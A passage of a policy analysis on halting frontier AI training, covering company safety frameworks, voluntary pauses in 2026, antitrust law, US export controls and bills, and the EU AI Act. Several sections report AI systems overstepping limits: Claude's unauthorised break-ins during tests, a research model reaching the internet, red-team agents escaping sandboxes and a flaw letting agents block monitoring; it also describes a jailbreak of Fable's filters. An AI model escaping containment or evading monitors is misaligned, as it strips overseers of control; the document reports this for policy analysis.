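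Google DeepMind's promise was looser. In its first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), the company wrote that if a model reached a warning level before the protections were ready, it would "put on hold further deployment or development" or adopt extra measures such as more precise tests. The second option meant it never had to stop training. The September 2025 version relied mainly on reviews before release and before large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

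In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta committed to withholding a "high" risk model from release and to "stop development" of a "critical" one if it could not reduce the risk. A model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so Meta could argue that a model no more dangerous than a rival's did not qualify.

Each company decided for itself whether a model had reached the level and whether the protections were sufficient, and each could rewrite its policy.

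### How Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic did so on 24 February 2026. Under version 3.0 of its policy, it publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports, and commits to delaying development only while it has a significant lead over competitors. Its stated reason was that if a careful developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

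Anthropic already had no assurance in 2023 that anyone else would stop. But the promise was easy to make then, because its models were far from the levels that would have triggered a pause. By 2026 they were much closer. The reason for the change may be sound, but it still makes any similar promise from a company less credible, since a company will find the best arguments against a promise when it becomes hard to keep.

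By June, both companies were saying that a pause depended on others. Anthropic suggested a coordinated slowdown, provided the other leading developers joined in. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

### What OpenAI did at the Critical level

OpenAI had to act on its own promise on 7 August that year, when it found preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. That level roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then allowed Astra to run only in its most isolated research environments and monitored every use of the model that involved tools. Some of Astra's training already met those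 requirements, but many other workloads stopped until engineers had moved them.

On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing it. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities.

The Critical level turned out to be a conditional limit that OpenAI enforced on itself. OpenAI can claim to have kept its promise as the framework worded it, since it specified stricter safeguards and moved the work behind them. But it wrote the standard after the model had apparently reached the level, judged its own compliance, and began selling the model 27 days after the first evidence. It had also announced in mid-August that it would revise the framework.

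The restrictions slowed OpenAI's work on Astra more than its work overall. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after 7 August, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%. They cover one week and one kind of training, but OpenAI concludes that researchers will find other uses for computing power that a new control frees. A halt on one model can therefore leave most of a company's progress intact.

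### The halts of 2026

The table lists the halts on training, internal use and release that OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves from the summer onwards.

| Company and date | What stopped | Trigger | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks | Resumed with tighter isolation and monitoring |
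| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Same attack, and Astra's abilities | Until 28 August | Restarted after smaller runs |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra work outside the most secure environments | Possible Critical rating | Varied by workload | Release began on 3 September |
| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and outside cyber tests | Claude's break-ins during tests | Several weeks for the training environments | Reassigned staff had to meet security criteria before returning |
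| OpenAI, from 20 September | Reinforcement learning, and other work with tools, on the most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, 28 September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | No end date | OpenAI had a GPT-6.2 Astra by early December |
| Anthropic, autumn | General release of some newer models | Filters against misuse not good enough | No end date | Still in force on 30 November |
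| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | No incident; protection of the weights, and alignment | At least six weeks | Due to end in January 2027 |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Use of a new frontier model to make later ones more capable | Worry about recursive self-improvement | 14 days per model | A trial |

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used its September pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its own research environments. Some succeeded. They found unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped from their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and restarted training. It said the agents had found no easy route out that also hid their activity from its monitors.

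OpenAI published this account on 23 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents prevent monitoring of hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). So the pause led to real repairs, but OpenAI alone decided that they were sufficient.

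Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By the end of the month, it had disclosed a pause in some of its own training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and pretraining researchers to safeguards.

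GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a product. OpenAI halted its rollout after its own researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But OpenAI continued that line of models, and by the time of Amodei's November essay had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, according to Diario TI.

Anthropic's pretraining delay stands out because it affects the largest stage of training and, according to the company, no incident prompted it. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough by January. Small-scale research continues during the delay (Mynavi News, 2026). Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, with more than 100 to follow. Amodei presents these measures as experiments and does not promise to keep them.

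Anthropic also kept releasing models. Tech Trenches points out that Claude Opus 5.5 appeared ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. An earlier delay may have hurt Anthropic more. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. But Anthropic had already finished that model and delayed only its release.

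### What it costs to stop alone

Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and both improve at the same speed. If it halts training for six weeks, it keeps half of its lead, and the world's most capable model arrives six weeks later than it would have. If it halts for a year, the rival passes it after three months, so the halt delays the frontier by only three months and leaves the company nine months behind.

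Stopping alone therefore brings no further benefit once the company has lost its lead, but the company's losses keep growing. This is a simplification, because rivals copy the leader and would have less to copy during a pause. Still, it explains why Anthropic now promises to delay only while it is ahead. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the same reasoning justifies halts of weeks or a few months, but rarely longer.

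Caution takes resources even without a halt. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for the inference (running a trained model) that it covers. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A company that doesn't know this cannot tell whether its pause is making anyone safer.

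A short halt may cost a company little. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day the company announced the delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors liked the delay, but they evidently did not panic. Nobody has tested how investors would react to a year-long halt.

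Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, responded to OpenAI's August measures by saying that keeping people in charge of their civilisation would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

### Whether companies may agree to stop together

A joint halt would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of pausing. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes how one could work. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work as well. They study the danger, put precautions in place and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Companies could do this under public pressure alone, by contract, through a shared auditor or because a law requires it.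 Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme promising but named competition law as a major obstacle.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to stop training would delay new products, and a customer could argue that it kept prices high and limited choice. A company that lost such a case could owe three times the customer's losses.

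Safety may not be a sufficient defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and only Congress could make an exception. Courts are more tolerant of safety standards that an industry writes openly and that let companies compete on how to meet them.

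European law poses a similar problem. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros because they had, in effect, agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission treated this as an illegal limit on technical development, which a shared ceiling on AI capability would also be likely to impose. AI companies could reply that, unlike the carmakers, they would be holding back something dangerous rather than something the public wanted. EU law does exempt some agreements whose benefits reach consumers, but the companies would have to prove those benefits, which would be difficult if the main one was that a disaster did not happen.

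OpenAI's November proposal calls for shared standards that "accommodate different technical approaches", according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. A rule that every company must be able to monitor its models would look like an ordinary safety standard, but an agreed limit on how capable models may become would look much more like a cartel's cap on output, even if the motive were good.

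Companies can pursue a pause without breaking antitrust law. Each can pause on its own and say so publicly, as long as it hasn't agreed with competitors to do so. They can also lobby together for a law that would stop all of them, and American courts have protected joint lobbying since the 1960s. The Defense Production Act also lets the US government sponsor voluntary agreements that give competitors a defence against antitrust claims. The Trump administration used this power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. A joint halt on training might fit under the same provision, though nobody seems to have tried it.

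Legal risk is probably not why AI developers have not jointly halted training. As far as the public record shows, no group of developers has drafted an agreement and then dropped it on legal advice, and no court has ruled on one. The companies have jointly called for a slower pace, which is legally safe, but they have not announced a shared date or level at which they would stop training.

### Short halts or a lasting ceiling

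Companies have sometimes stopped themselves for short periods. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted valuable work in 2026, sometimes within days of discovering a problem. But most of the halts on training followed an incident, and they ended when the company that called them was satisfied with its repairs.

No frontier developer has adopted a lasting ceiling, which would mean naming a level of capability, staying below it while rivals go past, and letting someone else decide when to lift the ceiling. OpenAI came closest in words when it wrote that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control and asked other developers to make the same commitment, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI named no level at which the commitment would apply, and it says its work is continuing.

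Voluntary halts can still prepare the way for a binding one, because legislators find it easier to require a practice that several companies already follow. But they may also reduce pressure for a law by making the companies look responsible, and it is hard to tell which effect is stronger. Some evidence, at least about Anthropic, should come in January 2027. If its security and alignment work is unfinished and a competitor has released a stronger model by then, Anthropic will have to choose between its schedule and its stated standard. Outsiders will learn which it chose only if its embedded evaluators can report it.

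## What the United States could do and is likely to do

Only a government could impose a lasting ceiling on AI training, and for most frontier companies that would be the US government. Federal agencies already have strong powers over technology, but Congress wrote most of them to keep things out of foreign hands or to increase production, not to stop American companies from making something at home.

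*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), concludes that these powers are not enough to support a full system for licensing the creation of frontier models, which would almost certainly need a new law. But some of them could support parts of such a system, and the government used one against a frontier company in June 2026.

### Export controls

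The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also privately notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public rulemaking. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

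A company that trains a model in its own American data centre exports nothing, so these rules do not cover the run itself, but they could restrict who works on it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, argues that a model's weights are the clearest case of controlled technology, so letting a foreign engineer handle them is probably a release. A licence requirement on weights could therefore bar every employee who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident from working with them. Frontier companies depend heavily on foreign researchers, so such an order could badly slow a training run, though the remaining staff could still finish it.

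President Biden's administration put the weights of some models on the control list, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded that rule in May 2025.

### How the government took two models offline

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, while Fable had filters meant to make it safe for general sale.

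Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence, and threatening criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

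The trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable's filters and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the technique narrow and the flaws minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models could identify the same flaws and every model tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

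On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. In his letter withdrawing the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to bring them back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he set no criteria for doing so.

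The legal basis was weak. Lutnick cited a regulation on exports for military intelligence use in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to every foreign national. He also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether either makes remote use of a model an export. Users send prompts and receive answers without seeing the weights, and Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release.

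Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. But the deemed-export rule leaves out the version of a program that computers run, even though people can reconstruct the source code from it. The House of Representatives evidently saw a gap in export law, because in January 2026 it passed a bill to extend that law to remote access.

On 18 June, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick what standard he had applied and whether other models with the same abilities would be treated the same way (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A legal technology company sued on 23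 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before any court had decided whether access is an export.

The letter limited who could use two finished models. Anthropic could still pretrain its next model, or even train the same weights further with American staff. The ban on foreign employees came closest to restricting training, but 18 days was too short to show how much it would have slowed the company.

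The episode shows how far a government can get on a doubtful legal theory. Anthropic complied within hours and argued afterwards. Two weeks later, a request alone was enough to get OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the administration had approved, Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. An administration that wanted to halt a training run could probably get some days or weeks of compliance with a similar letter, but it would need a better law to make the halt last.

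It is less clear that the administration was worried about AI itself. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable abilities. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic's own advertising for convincing the government that its model was dangerous. If he is right, companies have a reason to be less frank about risk, which would make any threshold harder to enforce.

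The order also contradicted an executive order Trump had signed ten days earlier, on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* asked companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to their strongest models before wider release. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. But the earlier order said that nothing in this scheme authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models.

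### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the president direct private industry for national defence, which Congress has since defined very broadly. One section allows the government to demand information. Biden's 2023 executive order used it to make developers report on large training runs, their security and their test results, until Trump revoked the order. This is the clearest case of an existing federal power being applied to training itself, but the section does not let the government stop a run.

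Title I of the act goes further. The president can make companies put certain contracts first, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities". The Institute for Law & AI describes two ways an administration might turn this into a partial licensing system. It could reserve scarce chips for companies that meet its safety requirements, or it could order companies that fail them to give priority to other work, which would in effect halt training.

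No president has used Title I in this way. The government has not used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the pandemic, it used priority orders to get more masks and ventilators, whereas a halt would use the act to restrict an activity. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in early 2026, but because the company refused to drop safeguards that limited military use of its models. According to Lawfare, a law designed for steel mills and tank factories is an awkward fit for such a dispute.

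Title I and the information power also expire unless Congress renews them, and the extension in force at the time of that threat ran only to September 2026. The clause on voluntary agreements between companies, which might protect a joint halt from antitrust claims, has no expiry date.

### Emergency powers

The broadest emergency statute is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It lets the president block or regulate transactions after declaring an emergency, but the threat must come wholly or largely from abroad, and the power mainly covers property in which a foreigner has an interest. An American company losing control of its own model is a domestic danger. A government lawyer might argue that foreign investors' stakes in the big AI companies give them an interest in almost everything those companies own. That reading would let the president regulate most of the American economy,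 so judges would probably reject it. The act also exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

The Supreme Court has become wary of such readings. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, it held that the same act does not let the president impose tariffs, even though the act mentions regulating imports. The act does not mention AI training. Presidents have no general emergency power either, since the Court ruled in 1952 that Truman could not seize the steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Ball and Frazier (2026) concluded in May that the administration could not even compel companies to submit their models for vetting.

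So an administration could use its existing powers to delay training and to learn a good deal about it, but a lasting ban or an enforceable conditional limit would require Congress to pass a law.

### What the bills would do

The most developed bill with a Republican sponsor is S. 2938, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, would have 90 days to set up a programme to test these systems, including adversarial tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not deploy its system, and violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket's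 summary.

The bill would not forbid training. It defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so a company could still train a model and use it for its own research. The summary mentions no score that a model must reach, which suggests that a developer could take part, score badly and still release the model. The minimum fine is $365 million a year, less than 0.04% of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in 2026. It would therefore deter a large company only if the courts imposed far more than the minimum.

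S. 2938 matters more for the permanent oversight that might follow it. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for that oversight, covering licensing, monitoring of computing hardware and possibly nationalisation. Congress would have to approve any change to which systems the bill covers, while the department in the Sanders–Casar bill could change its threshold itself. That makes the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold harder to abuse, but also likely to become outdated as training becomes more efficient.

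In October 2026 AI companies drafted a bill that would override certain state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when it poses imminent catastrophic harm, Common Dreams reported. Under that standard the government could almost never block training, because a half-trained model on a company's servers is rarely about to cause a catastrophe. Amodei's November proposal, a power to block training that poses an unacceptable risk, is far stronger.

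Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who doubts that Anthropic will lobby for Amodei's proposals, says this draft is the only federal bill the company has ever supported. He believes people at Anthropic now describe it as a mistake, which he does not find plausible. His claim that everything in Anthropic's lobbying record fits a company that wants as little oversight as possible is slightly overstated, because Anthropic endorsed California's transparency law in September 2025, though that law constrains companies only lightly. Bullock also proposes writing the bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic backs it in public, which is a fair test.

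### The White House accord and the states

The Trump administration's answer is an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a dedicated board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but no one can enforce it in court. It sets no threshold at which a company must stop training. An auditor could still be useful later, since a conditional limit would need someone who already knows how each company works.

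States have imposed more binding duties on AI developers than the federal government has. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

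New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will supervise them. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that provision was dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul.

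Neither law limits training. California came closest of any state to doing so with SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely before starting a training run that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Newsom vetoed it, partly because it regulated models by size and cost regardless of how people used them.

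A state could probably ban training within its own borders, but a company would then train somewhere else. Limits on data centres have a similar weakness. Hochul's order against AI data centres, called the first ban by any state in a Futurism headline listed by Wilkins, does not affect computing power in Texas. State laws matter more for the pressure they create, because companies that dislike differing state rules have a reason to accept a single federal one. The October draft would remove that pressure, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

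### From a Democratic Congress to a signed law

Unpassed bills from the old Congress, including S. 2938 and the Sanders–Casar ban, expire in early January 2027. The ban's sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the party's agenda "on day one". The majority chooses which bills get hearings and votes and can compel company executives to testify, so a proposal that sat in committee in 2026 could be debated publicly for months.

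Passing it is much harder. Wilkins doubts that moderate Democrats will support it, and the party has less divisive AI plans, such as rules on data centres' electricity use and on liability for AI products. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats before the election, so they would have needed to gain 13, more than any party has gained since 1958. A ban would therefore almost certainly need Republican votes, unless Democrats changed the Senate's rules.

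A bill that passed Congress would go to Trump, who could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if all members vote. Congress overrode him only once in his first term, on the annual defence bill in January 2021.

That bill suggests the more realistic route, which is to attach AI policy to a law that Congress has to pass every year. Congress often does this, and the Export Control Reform Act became law as part of a defence bill in 2018. A president would find it awkward to veto a bill that funds military pay because of a clause on AI. But negotiators usually keep only clauses that both parties can accept, so compulsory testing, incident reports or protection of model weights are more likely to survive than a ban. Democrats could also tax large training runs through the budget process, which needs only a simple majority in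 the Senate, although Trump would still have to sign the bill.

Even Amodei's June 2026 request for a government power to block dangerous releases went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. The summer's incidents and the election have since moved Washington closer to his position, but an outright ban on training still looks unlikely before a new president takes office in January 2029. Compulsory testing is plausible before then. A conditional limit on training is less likely than compulsory testing but more likely than a ban, and would probably need either Trump's support or an incident serious enough to split his party.

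### Whether a ban would survive in court

Congress has the power to regulate interstate commerce, which clearly covers training a model that will be sold nationwide. Companies would find it harder to win compensation for a ban than they might expect. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court let Kansas outlaw brewing without paying a brewer whose buildings lost most of their value.

Whether a ban would violate free speech protections is a more open question. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code is protected expression, and a developer could argue the same for a model. The government would answer that it is regulating an industrial process, not a message. That argument is fairly strong for a ban on training but weaker for a ban on publishing model weights.

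The definition of superintelligence is probably the weakest part of the Sanders–Casar bill. A criminal law must make clear what it forbids, and in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing statute because nobody could reliably tell which crimes it covered. A developer facing 20 years in prison would argue that the phrase "most domains" in the bill's definition is no clearer. The compute threshold for the temporary pause is a number, so it does not have this problem. A law would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it imposed prison only for exceeding the compute threshold and used the definition only in licensing decisions that a company could appeal.

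Legal challenges would matter even if they failed, because a judge could suspend the law while the case went on. The best models are replaced every few months, so a year's suspension might let developers train the systems that the law was meant to stop.

### What would signal a change

A Republican co-sponsor on the new version of the ban would be the most telling sign in Congress that it might pass. Hawley is the obvious candidate, since his own bill would have officials study licensing and nationalisation. Sanders has been looking for allies on the right, and in September he attended a conference on AI alongside Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. A hearing would mean less, because the majority can hold one on a bill that has no prospect of passing.

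The main executive action to watch for is a formal rule putting model weights back on the export control list, which would give Commerce lasting and more defensible control over who may work on a model during training. A new order making the 30-day access period compulsory would be a smaller step, but it would abandon the 2 June promise that the government was not creating a licence. Renewing the Defense Production Act with explicit language on AI training would go further than either.

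Trump's stated opposition is weaker evidence against a ban than it seems. His administration said on 2 June 2026 that it was not requiring licences for AI models, then required them for two models on 12 June after a single report of a flaw that weaker models could also find. An incident that killed people or shut down a power grid could change its position at least as quickly, although an order written in ten days would probably have the same legal weaknesses as Lutnick's letter.

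## What the European Union, the United Kingdom and China could do and are likely to do

American companies train most frontier models in American data centres, so the EU and the UK have less direct control over training than the US government does. Their leverage comes mostly from their markets, because a company that wants European customers has to follow European rules. China has its own frontier companies, and its courts and legislature can do little to restrain its government.

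### What the EU requires above 10^25 operations

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a "systemic risk", though its developer can argue that it is an exception. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. It can change the threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

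A developer can train without permission, but it has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing power in advance, the notice can be due before the training run ends. Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft.

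The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, if necessary with access to its source code. It can also ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of 30 billion euros, that is up to 900 million.

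### Whether the Commission could stop a training run

The European Commission almost certainly could not stop the training of a new model. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development until a company places the model on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models still in development. The Commission might therefore know that a company was training the most capable model ever built and have no power to stop it.

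A court would probably conclude that a developer has to answer for how it built a model only once it sells that model, because Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act explicitly excludes development work done before a model is placed on the market. The argument for earlier obligations is that Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and that the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its large pretraining run.

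If the model is already on sale in the EU, the research exclusion no longer clearly protects it, and the guidelines treat later training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle. If an evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern about such a model, the Commission could ask for measures to reduce the risk, which might include pausing a round of reinforcement learning. The developer could probably avoid these measures and continue the training by withdrawing the model from the EU.

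| Situation | What the Commission could do |
|---|---|
| A company trains a new model and sells nothing in the EU | Nothing under the AI Act |
| A company trains a new model while selling older ones in the EU | Receive notice of the run and restrict the older models if they pose a risk |
| A company trains further a model already on sale in the EU | Ask for measures to reduce a risk, arguably including a pause |
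| A company offers a finished model in the EU | Evaluate it, restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company |

These answers are the same for a data centre in Paris and one in Texas, because the Act applies to anyone who sells in the EU. The law is least certain when a company finishes a model and uses it only internally. According to the Act's preamble, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but the preamble creates no duties by itself. The Commission could therefore have no control over a model that speeds up a company's research from an American data centre, even though people who worry about recursive self-improvement fear this kind of model most.

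The closest thing Europe has to a conditional limit on training is a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission received in its final version in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, as they do in their safety policies. But they use the code to show that they comply with the law, so this promise would be harder to drop than the earlier pledge that Anthropic dropped.

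### What a training ban in Article 5 would take

The Commission reviews the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 every year but cannot add to it alone. It would have to propose an amendment, which would need approval from the European Parliament and from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four states with more than 35% of the population can block a proposal. France, Germany and Italy, which opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in 2023, together have about 47% and would need only one more state to block an amendment.

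An amendment to the AI Act can pass fairly quickly if few people object. The Commission proposed a law mainly to simplify and delay other parts of the Act, and lawmakers added bans on AI-generated sexual images to it. Those bans took effect in December 2026, about a year after the Commission's proposal. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption.

To ban training under Article 5 of the AI Act, lawmakers would have to do more than add the word "training" to it. They would have to create an exception to Article 2(8), because otherwise the ban would not apply until the model was on the market. They would have to decide who enforces the ban, since national authorities mostly police Article 5 while the Commission supervises general-purpose models. They would also have to set a threshold. The existing one of 10^25 operations is the obvious candidate, but it already covers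 models on sale, so a ban at that level would outlaw making products that Europeans use every day.

A ban on training inside the EU would mainly affect European companies such as France's Mistral, while American companies could keep training elsewhere. To reach them, the EU could ban the sale of any model whose training broke the rule. A 2024 regulation, due to apply from December 2027, will do this for products made with forced labour anywhere in the world. It is a good precedent because it bans products for how they were made, not for what they do. But the AI rule would be harder to enforce, because customs officers can inspect a factory's supply chain, while outsiders can't easily tell how a company trained a model.

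No member state could easily act alone. The AI Act is meant to prevent national restrictions on developing AI unless the Act allows them. A French law against training superintelligence would therefore probably conflict with EU law, unless France could justify it on grounds of national security.

European leaders have taken the risk seriously without proposing a halt. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction in her annual address to the Parliament in 2023, and in May 2025 she said she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year. But the Commission has announced a 20-billion-euro fund for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, so that Europe can train very large models. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, a training run using one whole site would pass the EU's threshold in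 about 28 hours. The Commission is unlikely to propose banning frontier training while it is funding it. A more plausible next step is to extend the existing duties to models that companies use only internally, which would also address some of the ban advocates' concerns.

### What Britain could do

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion piece by a signatory of that year's open letter against superintelligence, complained that no bill had appeared more than a year after the election. It proposed making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with enforcement by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models.

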